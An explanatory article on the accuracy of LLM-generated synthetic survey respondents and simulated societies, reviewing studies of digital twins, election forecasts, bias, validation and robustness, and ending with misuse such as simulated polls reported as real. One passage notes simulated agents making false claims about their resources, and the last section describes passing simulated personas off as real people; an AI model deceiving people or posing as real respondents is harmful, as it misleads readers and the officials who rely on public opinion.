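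The interview-based agents of Park, Zou and colleagues seemed to do much better. Volunteers and their agents both took the General Social Survey, a questionnaire on Americans' attitudes, as Scientific American's *Can a generative AI agent accurately mimic my personality* describes. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports a score of 85%. This is higher than the share of answers the agents matched, because it adjusts for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers. The researchers had the volunteers retake the survey two weeks later and divided each agent's accuracy by its volunteer's consistency. If a volunteer repeats 80% of the answers and the agent matches 68%, the agent's score is 68/80, or 85%.

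The General Social Survey may also be an unusually easy test. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 estimated national results far more accurately on this survey than on six other survey programmes, and they suspect that memorisation is the reason. A model trained on published results can guess the most common answer to a question, which will often be right even for a person it has no information about.

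The third result, about experiments, comes from a study that Hewitt and colleagues circulated in 2024 and *Nature* published in 2026 with Ashokkumar as first author. According to the economist Bickley, the researchers collected 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants, gave GPT-4 the experimental messages and survey questions along with descriptions of hypothetical respondents, and had it estimate the answers under each condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and the model often identified which messages were more effective.

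An experimental effect is a difference between two groups, so a model can predict it correctly even when its estimate for each group is wrong. If a model overstates support for a policy by seven points both among people who saw a message and among people who didn't, the errors cancel. The correlation between predicted and real effects can also be perfect when the predictions are wrong, for example if every predicted effect is twice the size of the real one. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can help choose which messages to test on people, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate how many people support a policy.

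### Predicting one person's answers

The largest test of digital twins is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built twins from DAPLab's *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the same people in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. They registered the comparisons in advance, which stops researchers from reporting only the ones that worked.

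On average, a digital twin's answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the person it modeled, so a typical twin accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people's answers. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona. Gupta (September 2026) also reported the study in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

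The correlation of 0.20 and the score of 85% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement. A model that always answers "agree" is right for 80% of them, but its answers don't distinguish the people who agree from those who disagree. High accuracy can therefore come from predicting the most common answer, while the correlation reflects what the twin captures about its own person. The interviews may also have been better source material than the questionnaires. But the generic persona did almost as well as the twins, so five hundred answers seem to add surprisingly little.

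*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared 14,000 synthetic respondents with the real people they were based on, who had taken part in the European Social Survey across 28 countries. On 15 attitude questions, the real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the synthetic ones along about five. If everyone's view on immigration predicted all their other views, there would be just one dimension. Leaving the three most influential facts out of the personas removed about half of the variation that the personas explained. The models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, behaved as if they applied a simple rule to a few facts about each person, so a synthetic respondent is likely to be a poor match for someone whose opinions don't follow from those facts.

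StatSocial, which sells digital twins, acknowledges in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that twins predict an individual's exact answers with only modest accuracy, and recommends them for groups of people.

### The tests of autumn 2026

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built a synthetic survey from digital twins and compared the results with its own polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the synthetic survey estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in human polling, since only real people answer its surveys, according to Deane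 (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven topics, from health to crime, and the groups were defined by characteristics such as sex, income and employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto warns about using such models for policy design and for health or employment counselling, which often concern these same people.

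The cleanest test is Verasight's forecast of 14 US Senate races, because nobody could have known the results in advance. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed model of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

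| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. The errors also look large because they are measured on the margin between the candidates. If a candidate was expected to get 48% of the two-party vote and got 52%, the margin is off by eight points, twice the error in the candidate's vote share.

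Much of the synthetic forecast's disadvantage came from its stronger lean. Once the average lean is subtracted from both, the typical errors are about 6 points for the synthetic forecast and 5 for the polls. The adjustment to the 2024 result may have contributed to the lean, since the synthetic answers were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Fourteen races are too few to settle how the methods compare in general, and polls taken five weeks before an election are usually less accurate than later ones. But the researchers gave the synthetic forecast every advantage they could, and models are trained on a great deal of text about elections.

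Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* makes clear that the company sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones fail. Companies that sell synthetic panels report better results. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* gives a mean absolute error (the average distance between estimated and true shares) of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies. Its twins put Trump at 49.2% in the 2024 election, compared with his actual 49.9%. However, published benchmarks may be in a model's training data, and a company can choose which studies to include. The two companies' results also conflict less than their marketing suggests, because Verasight's twins did well on familiar questions too.

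### How the errors look

The most common complaint is that synthetic answers have too little variety. In Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, 25% of real respondents chose "Daily" when asked how often they take a break from digital devices for their wellbeing, but no synthetic respondents did. On questions that allowed several answers, the models almost never picked some options that more than 5% of people had chosen. A company that relies on synthetic answers could wrongly conclude that a product for people with unusual habits has no customers.

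Synthetic respondents also differ from one another in the wrong ways. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that the models misrepresented how those attitudes relate to one another. Models can also exaggerate the differences between respondents, as the "decision models" did in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a psychological test of 47 models.

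One kind of variety that synthetic respondents can lack is the answer "don't know." FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an early Verasight test in which about 3% of people gave this answer about Donald Trump or the congressional vote, while the models almost never did. A three-point gap hardly matters on those questions. On an obscure regulation, though, the most important finding may be that half the public has no opinion, and a model that always picks a side would hide it.

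Synthetic respondents can exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Pew's twins exaggerated them. In the Senate test, the synthetic respondents got the direction of most divides right but made them too small. Ratto found that models exaggerated some differences and understated others, depending on the topic, and rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services, the models showed no differences where real people had reported them. Shrinking every gap by the same amount therefore can't correct the results.

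An accurate total can hide large errors within groups. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a proposal, so total support is 50%. If the synthetic respondents put support at 85% and 15%, the total is still 50%, but each group is off by 25 points and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 70. The total would also be correct if the synthetic respondents put support at 50% in both groups, with no gap at all. Either result would mislead a politician about how divided the public is.

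Real tests show milder versions of this. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested the THESEUS system, which was off by 6.6 points for the public as a whole but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled every group towards an even split. Morris's earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report* found an average error of 8 points for demographic groups, and FlowingData mentions errors as large as 15 points for Black respondents.

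A cheap substitute for real respondents would help most with small groups, because pollsters struggle to find enough of their members. But Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested 18 models and found that they did substantially worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. Reordering the facts in a persona, without changing them or the question, could also move the overall result by ten points or more.

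Synthetic respondents are less accurate on unfamiliar questions. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points on the congressional vote, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Giving it live news didn't help. In Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight put questions submitted by outside researchers to 2,000 American adults and a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic answers failed to reproduce the human pattern on both political and non-political questions, and the type of question mattered as well as the topic.

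The date of a question may matter less than its subject. Bang and colleagues found that models did better on polls taken after the models' training had ended than on older surveys. But the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. A new poll about a well-known president may be easier than an old one about local government in a country the training data hardly covers.

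### Why 5,000 synthetic respondents are hardly better than 500

In an ordinary poll, more respondents mean less random error. If opinion is evenly split, the typical sampling error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 random respondents and 0.7 with 5,000. But sampling error is only part of the total:

typical error = √(bias² + sampling error²)

If a model overstates support for a proposal by 6.7 points every time, the typical error with 500 synthetic respondents is √(6.7² + 2.2²), or about 7.1 points, where 2.2 is the sampling error. With 5,000 respondents, the sampling error falls to 0.7 and the typical error is √(6.7² + 0.7²), or about 6.7 points. Using ten times as many respondents reduces the typical error by less than half a point, and adding more can't bring it below 6.7 because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

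Verasight also found that enlarging its synthetic sample from 500 to 5,000 respondents barely reduced the error, which went from 6.8 points to 6.7. The usual margin of error for a poll of 5,000 people is about 1.4 points. Printing that margin next to a synthetic result would suggest a precision that the result doesn't have.

Real polls have biases too, for example because some kinds of people don't answer the phone. In the Senate test, the polling averages leaned towards Republicans by 3.8 points, and interviewing more people in the same way might not have helped. Synthetic panels differ from real polls only in degree here, but the difference matters when a panel charges per respondent, because adding synthetic respondents stops being useful after the first few hundred.

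Using several models doesn't remove the bias either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models and found that when the best one missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The two were also much closer to each other than to the truth. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right, as it is with reviewers in an agent team.

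Better models might still reduce the bias, but the evidence is mixed. Bang and colleagues found that larger and more expensive models consistently did better. Verasight found no improvement from newer ones, and in *Probable but Not Valid* the newest release in most product lines scored below its predecessor. The tests measure different things. Bang and colleagues had models estimate the share of a population choosing each answer, whereas *Probable but Not Valid* looks at whether simulated individuals answer a whole questionnaire as real ones do. Models may be improving at the first task without improving much at the second. In that study, an ordinary statistical model fitted to other people's answers did as well as the best of the 47 language models. (The test has limits of its own: with only 100 respondents, it couldn't distinguish the best models from real people.)

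### Measurement or forecast

A poll is a measurement, however imperfect, because it collects new information from people, and its results can surprise even the pollster. A silicon sample forecasts what people would say, based on what they and others have said before. Tewari compares the poll to a thermometer and the silicon sample to a weather forecast. A forecast can be excellent for months and then miss a sudden storm, while a thermometer shows the drop in temperature even if nobody expected it.

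Modern polling also involves a lot of prediction, as a defender of synthetic respondents could point out. Pollsters adjust their samples to match the population and estimate who will vote, which explains why polls can share a bias. But these adjustments start from answers that people gave. If a scandal changes people's minds, a well-run poll the next day will pick up at least some of the change, while a model with no data from after the scandal can only predict it.

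The result is a forecast, and forecasts are useful when they have a track record. Buyers should look for predictions that were fixed before anyone knew the outcome, as Verasight's were for the Senate races, and for reports that include the misses along with the hits. Election forecasts can eventually be checked against the votes, but most opinions can be checked only by polling real people, so a company that replaced all its polls with simulations couldn't tell when the simulations went wrong. It should at least label the results as simulated, because readers will otherwise take them for measurements.

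### What a few real answers can add

Bang and colleagues express a forecast's accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. They estimate it as

*r* = *V* / *G*

where *G* is the model's average squared error and *V* is the average variance of a single person's answer. On 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, the sixteen models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, they were worth 7 to 49. For a question on which opinion splits 60 to 40, a sample of 49 people has a typical error of 7 points, so even the best figure corresponds to a rather bad poll.

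The averages also hide large differences between surveys and between questions. On surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations with less presence online, the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 real respondents. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. Users can't tell beforehand which questions those will be, so Bang and colleagues advise against relying on a model alone for any single high-stakes decision.

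A model can still add something to a small survey. If *n* people were interviewed, with an average result *x*, and the model predicts *c*, the combined estimate is

(*n* · *x* + *w* · *c*) / (*n* + *w*)

The weight *w* is the number of people the model counts as, and the best choice is *w* = *r*. Suppose 52% of 100 people support a proposal, and a model worth 25 respondents (*r* = 25) predicts 62%. The combined estimate is (100 · 52 + 25 · 62) / 125, or 54%, and on average it is as accurate as a poll of 125 people. With 1,000 interviews, the same model would raise the total to only 1,025, which hardly justifies the effort of using it.

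The weight *w* should reflect the model's accuracy, not the number of synthetic respondents. If a company mixes its 100 interviews with 5,000 synthetic ones and counts them all equally, *w* is 5,000 and the real answers barely affect the result. By the same formula, the mixture is worth about 26 respondents, far fewer than the 100 the company interviewed.

Real answers help more when they correct the model's errors directly. Suppose a model predicts 55% support in the whole population and 65% among people under thirty, and a poll finds that the true overall figure is 48%. The model's total was seven points too high. If it overstated the young by about as much, a better estimate for them is 48% plus the predicted ten-point gap, or 58%. Bang and colleagues call the real result an anchor. If the two errors are of equal size and have a correlation of ρ, anchoring multiplies the model's worth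 by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

Anchoring makes the model worth two and a half times as much when its errors for a group and its errors for the whole population have a correlation of 0.8. At 0.5 anchoring changes nothing, and below that it makes the estimates worse. The correlations for the models tested ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

The table shows average results for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study. The results cover twenty groups in weekly American polls.

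| Estimate for a group | Worth in real respondents from that group |
|---|---|
| The real overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| The model alone | 27 |
| The real overall result plus the model's predicted gap | 116 |
| The model with the real overall result in its prompt | 163 |
| The same, combined with 25 real people from the group | 186 |

The choice of groups probably explains much of the difference between the top two rows and Ratto, who found models less accurate than the survey average. Bang and colleagues include political groups such as party members, whose views are far from the average and fairly easy to predict. For men and women, whose views are close to the average, the overall survey result was as useful as 179 respondents, while the best model alone was only as useful as 34. Most of the models they tested were also weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

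An anchor can't correct every distortion. In the example with two equal groups, the model's total is already right, so adding the predicted gaps to the real total gives the same 85% and 15%. Only answers from the groups themselves would reveal the problem, but a small sample is enough. With 50 people from each group, the typical sampling error is about 7 points, so an error of 25 points would be hard to miss.

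The real answers should also come from the same survey as the questions being predicted. Bang and colleagues put the results of about 29 questions into the prompt and tested the model on other questions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents with no results in the prompt, 31 with results from other pollsters in the same week, and 54 with results from the same survey. Results helped most when they came from the same series as the question being predicted, such as ratings of several politicians. For a question that the pollster had asked a few weeks earlier, the old result alone was worth 286 respondents, far more than any model's prediction.

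With a budget for 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the model's prediction was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions each and letting the model fill in the rest was equivalent to having 72. All of these results concern the share of people choosing each answer. They don't show whether a model gets the links between a person's answers right, so a researcher who wants to know whether lonely people distrust the government still has to ask the same people about both.

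## Whether simulated societies behave like real ones

Synthetic respondents answer surveys alone, but the members of a simulated society react to one another, and their reactions can magnify a small error. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point to the threshold models that the sociologist Granovetter published in 1978. In such a model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have joined. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. Now suppose a simulation gets 99 of the thresholds right but gives the person with threshold 1 a threshold of 2. The first person starts and nobody follows, so the simulation produces one rioter instead of 100.

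An accurate average doesn't help either, because if every agent had the crowd's average threshold of 49.5, nobody would start. Language models carry this risk because their answers vary too little. Wu and colleagues describe them as acting as an "average persona". In one experiment, players had to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as human players, such as 33 and 50, but chose less popular numbers much less often than they did.

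For other questions, errors about individuals hardly matter. In Schelling's 1971 model of housing, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and a mixed town becomes segregated. Wu and colleagues cite a version with language-model agents in which the town became segregated even though the agents were fairly similar. The amount of realistic variety a simulation needs therefore depends on the question.

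Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe two ways in which a model's flaws can distort a whole society. Errors may grow as agents pass them on, so that repeated runs end in different places. Or the agents may drift towards the opinions their model favours by default, so that every run ends in the same wrong place. Researchers who check only whether their runs agree will miss the drift. Taillandier and colleagues suggest measuring how far the differences between agents shrink:

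homogenisation = 1 − (variance of opinions now / variance at the start)

If the variance falls from 2 to 0.5, the index is 0.75. Real groups of people also converge, so the index is informative only when compared with theirs.

### One pattern, several causes

A simulation can also produce the right pattern for the wrong reason. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that Schelling's model makes segregation seem a natural result of residents' preferences and leaves out explanations such as structural racism and red-lining, the refusal of loans in certain neighbourhoods. A model in which residents don't care who their neighbours are but banks discriminate could produce a similar map, so the map alone can't show which process caused the segregation.

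Modellers call this problem equifinality. Taillandier and colleagues explain that modellers usually address it by requiring one simulation to match several patterns at once, at different levels. In the housing example, these could be the map, the rate at which each group moves and the number of refused loans. A wrong rule may reproduce one of them by luck but is less likely to reproduce all three. This works less well for language-model agents, because the rule behind their decisions is in the model's parameters, where researchers can't inspect it.

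With language models, another possible cause is that their training data include social science. If simulated users form an echo chamber, a group where people mostly hear from those who agree with them, the model may be reproducing descriptions of echo chambers from that data.

### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose researchers simulate how a rumour spreads on a forum. They could offer five kinds of evidence that the simulation is right.

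| Evidence | What the researchers show | Why the simulation could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility to a reader | People find the agents' posts believable | Believable posts can spread in an unrealistic way |
| Match to past data | The rumour reaches about as many users as a real one did | The researchers may have tuned the simulation to that rumour, or the model may have read about it |
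| Match of mechanism | The rumour spreads for the same reason as a real one, for example because friends repeat it | Something the simulation leaves out may matter more on a real forum |
| Stability under changed settings | The result survives a reworded prompt, another model or a new random start | Every version may share the same error |
| Success on new cases | The simulation predicts the spread of a rumour that had not yet started | Success with one kind of rumour may not carry over to another |

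Plausibility is weak evidence that a simulated society behaves like a real one. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for the mistake of judging a decision to be sound because the agent explains it well. They suggest that reviewers look at what agents did, such as their votes or payments, without reading the explanations. In one simulated world, agents kept up a plausible conversation while making false claims about the resources they had.

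### How researchers have checked their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers that try to imitate human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. They left out task-solving systems such as MetaGPT and studies of synthetic survey respondents. To check their simulations, fourteen papers relied mainly on a resemblance to well-known social patterns, twelve on the judgement of people or language models, and twelve on data from real people. Some papers had more than one main method. Fifteen of the 35 used only subjective checks. One person classified all the papers, so someone else might get slightly different counts.

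Even a comparison with real data can test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects users, matching their writing style is of little help. Larooij and Törnberg would rather test whether agents share posts and form links as users do. They are also wary of studies that use one language model to judge how realistic another is, since both models may represent people in the same way.

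Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in 21 prominent studies, some of which are also in the other review. Fourteen compared their agents with people. All of them compared average behaviour, but only nine compared how much behaviour varied, and most of those found too little variation among the agents. Nine of the 21 studies were about questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise. Only four of those nine checked both the average and the variation.

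Cost is one reason researchers skip checks. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a simulation with 100 agents, each of which has ten interactions in each of 100 steps. That makes 100,000 calls to the model, each with 100 tokens in and 100 out. At OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025, one run would have cost about $5, and thirty runs about $150. Agents with long memories or expensive models cost far more, but the cost of a simulation this size hardly justifies reporting only one run.

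### The case for simulating societies

Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *LLM social simulations are a promising research method*. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper argues that simulations can overcome practical barriers to collecting data from people if researchers manage problems such as bias and a lack of diversity. Researchers cannot rerun an election under different rules, and some experiments on people would be slow, expensive or unethical.

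Researchers can measure a language model's biases and sometimes correct them, so bias alone doesn't make the model useless. Pollsters, for example, can anchor a model's estimates to real answers. Simulations can also be useful where researchers can't study people directly. But neither point shows that a society of well-corrected agents would behave like a real one.

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the conditions agents act under should not be treated as secondary to the realism of individual agents, because the same people can behave very differently under other voting rules, prices or moderation policies. More realistic personas would not, for example, have replaced the recommendation feed that kept news spreading in the social media simulation OASIS. Li and Tao are responding to the view, which they attribute to Anthis and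 colleagues, that the main obstacle is making individual agents realistic.

Timing also affects how closely a simulation matches a real society. In many simulations, agents act one after another, each reading what the last one wrote, while real people act at overlapping times and miss a lot. Designers must decide what agents know at the start, too. If a researcher announces a new tax in every agent's prompt, all the agents learn of it at once. In a real city, many residents would first hear of the tax when the bill arrived, so a simulated protest could start too early and grow too large.

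Li and Tao therefore want researchers to write down who can see what, who acts when, and how actions change the world, and to log each step. They also want tests that change one of these rules at a time, and reports that state how uncertain the results are. They argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and software defaults, where they are harder to find. This is their answer to a critic who could object that so many explicit rules would make the agents as rigid as those in older simulations. Their answer seems right, although someone must first know the rules of the real institution.

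### Thirty simulated months of a forum

Most studies draw conclusions from a single run. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, instead ran a simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods on a real forum, the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit.

Each run started with 50 agents, with agents joining and leaving every day. Each agent's persona set its age, education, interests, right-of-centre political position and tendency towards toxic language, which was very low for most agents. At each turn, an agent could do nothing or choose one of two randomly drawn actions, such as writing a comment or sharing one of 1,000 links taken from the real forum. The agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items when they opened a thread.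 The researchers used an "uncensored" language model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, because most models produce text that is too polite for a quarrelsome forum.

| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Real forum | 99% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Overlap |
| Users | 610 | 591 | Overlap |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Overlap |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | Simulation higher |
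| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | Simulation higher |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 | Simulation higher |

(The toxicity score is the probability, estimated by another model, that a text is toxic.)

The three overlaps are weaker evidence than they look. Tomašević and colleagues had used ten periods of the same forum to set how many agents joined and left and how often they posted, so the numbers of users and posts were partly the result of tuning. The real forum's intervals are also wide, so overlap is easy to achieve. For opening posts, the interval is 495 to 642 for the forum and 577 to 610 for the simulation. With 30 periods on each side, the real months must have varied more than four times as much as the simulated ones. Some of this difference is expected, because every run began with the same settings while the forum changed over the years, but the simulation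 therefore doesn't show what an unusual month looks like.

The simulation was less accurate about who interacted with whom. In a typical period on Voat, the most active 1% of posters wrote 30.4% of the opening posts, compared with 5.1% in the simulation. Voat had a small core of well-connected users, about 5% of its largest connected group, while the simulated core was looser and almost four times as large. Fewer pairs interacted more than once in the simulation than on Voat. Tomašević and colleagues attribute these differences to the missing memory, the simplified feed and a tight limit on how much an agent could do in one round. Without memory, an agent can't seek out users it has argued with before, and a limit of ten actions per round makes it hard for any agent to dominate the forum.

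Simulated opening posts were also about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall average. Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the personas, the links and the prompts for opening posts encouraged agents to start with a provocation. In a separate ten-day test, neutral personas reduced toxicity by 46.7%, whereas removing only the agents' politics changed little.

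Of the simulated topics, 99.6% had a counterpart on the real forum, Voat, but the researchers had made a match more likely by giving the agents technology-related interests and links from that forum. The figure also shows only that the agents rarely strayed from what Voat users discussed; they may not have covered all of it.

Tomašević and colleagues describe the result as agreement on a coarse scale. They chose a small forum with short threads, which suits agents without memory, and expect bigger mismatches in larger communities. The simulation might help someone estimate how busy such a forum would be, but it would mislead anyone studying how a few users come to dominate it.

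### Changing the prompt, the model or the setting

A simulation's close match to a real society can still depend on a detail that nobody thought important. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness audit supports. Such an audit repeats the simulation with reasonable alternative settings and reports which results still hold.

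Their most striking example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers gave both agents the persona of a strategic player who wants as many points as possible, and formatted the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, pairs of agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph.

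The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and almost absent with DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point). Newer models have since replaced all four and may not react the same way. Describing the same game in moral terms also made the agents more cooperative, but changing how they saw the record of earlier moves had little effect.

Studies of cooperation among language models contradict each other. Wu and colleagues describe one in which models forgave a partner who often defected, and another in which a single betrayal could end cooperation permanently. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the contradiction, so neither finding can be assumed to hold for language models in general, let alone for people.

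Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The agents' opinions were fixed, so an echo chamber could form only through their choice of whom to interact with. Making the starting network slightly more like-minded raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the agents remembered, or how often they were active, made no significant difference. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, which leaves some doubt about the small effect of the longer feed but hardly any about a gap of 76 points.

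Some sensitivity to a simulation's setup is acceptable. Real echo chambers presumably also depend on who knows whom, so if a result changes with the network, researchers only need to narrow their claim, for example to "this happens in networks where like-minded people are already connected". But if the result changes when they reformat a paragraph of the prompt as a list, it shows the effect of the prompt and can't be used as evidence about society.

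Ye and colleagues agree that other methods are also sensitive to small choices, but reply that other fields have standard ways of testing for this sensitivity. Even a thorough audit can't replace a comparison with people, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Which claims need which evidence

Wu and colleagues want every study to state its limits. They say researchers should claim only broad patterns if agents vary too little. A researcher could use the guessing game to show that players cluster around certain numbers, but not to estimate what share of people choose each number. An agent's explanation of its own guess is also weak evidence of why a person would make that guess.

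**Generating hypotheses** needs the least evidence, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the companies that build AI models and the evaluators, funders and regulators around them. In the simulation, keeping test questions and their weighting secret brought most test scores closer to users' satisfaction but widened the gap for a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to investigate on real tests, not as a prediction. For this use, Ye and colleagues ask only for signs that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random start. Taillandier and colleagues add that real data must be able to prove the hypothesis wrong.

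Comparing mechanisms requires a controlled experiment inside the simulation. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) run the same simulated world with and without one extra sentence in each agent's profile. The sentence states a rule, such as a preference for mixed neighbourhoods. They predict the rule's effect in advance and repeat the comparison with different models and wordings. Of 23 rules tested across four simulated worlds, 12 clearly changed the outcome in the predicted direction. One rule, a dislike of inequality, could shift the outcome in either direction depending on its wording.

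A correct prediction doesn't confirm the explanation, so Liu and colleagues also check the order of events. In one world, cooperation was supposed to spread as agents copied one another, but some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did. Copying could not have caused that change. Taillandier and colleagues propose another test, which replaces the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice equally often. If the same social pattern appears, the agents' conversations don't explain it. Passing both tests shows that a mechanism works in the simulation. Experiments or records of real behaviour are needed to show whether it also works among people.

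**Forecasting a policy's effect** needs the most evidence, because people may act on the forecast. Taillandier and colleagues think precise forecasts from unconstrained language-model agents are currently unsupported. Wu and colleagues warn that a model may recognise past events even when names and dates are removed, so tests on those events can't settle whether it can forecast new ones.

A city council that wants to simulate a new tax should ask the developers for forecasts they recorded before tax changes took effect elsewhere. Those forecasts should also beat a simple guess, such as the average effect of similar taxes in the past. Without that track record, the council could still use the simulation to find out which groups of residents might object, and then ask them.

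## How synthetic social behaviour can be misused

Synthetic social behaviour is misused when somebody passes simulated people off as real, or uses them to influence real people who don't know about it. A city council that trusts a bad simulation has made an honest mistake, which is different from misuse. Publishers can present simulated answers as public opinion, and fraudsters can have language models fill in surveys meant for people. Campaigners can test manipulative messages on simulated voters, and propagandists can place artificial personas among real users. Simulated polls mislabelled as real ones have already appeared in the news, while autonomous crowds of artificial personas are still mostly a predicted risk.

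### Simulated answers published as polls

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported answers from simulated respondents as the views of real Americans. It said that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that fewer than half know the rate is higher in the United States than in comparable countries. The start-up Aaru had simulated the respondents and explained this at the bottom of the release, according to 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls. Axios later added a note identifying Aaru as an "AI simulation research firm", as Tangermann reports in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

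Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real respondents, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. The agents made up nearly a quarter of the total. If 50% of the people and 70% of the agents had supported a proposal, the combined result would have been almost 55%.

Simulated poll figures mislead readers who mistake a prediction for a measurement. They can also harm the people whose opinions they replace. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, says that polls let leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. A health department that relied on simulated mothers might never learn of a problem that no earlier survey had covered.

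That harm is so far only a fear. In the Axios case, a mislabelled number reached readers, but the case doesn't show that a government stopped consulting people because of it. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries more broadly that political leaders may ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer to the public. The public's picture of itself would then be partly artificial. 50+1 fears a similar loop, in which simulations learn from polls that already contain simulated answers.

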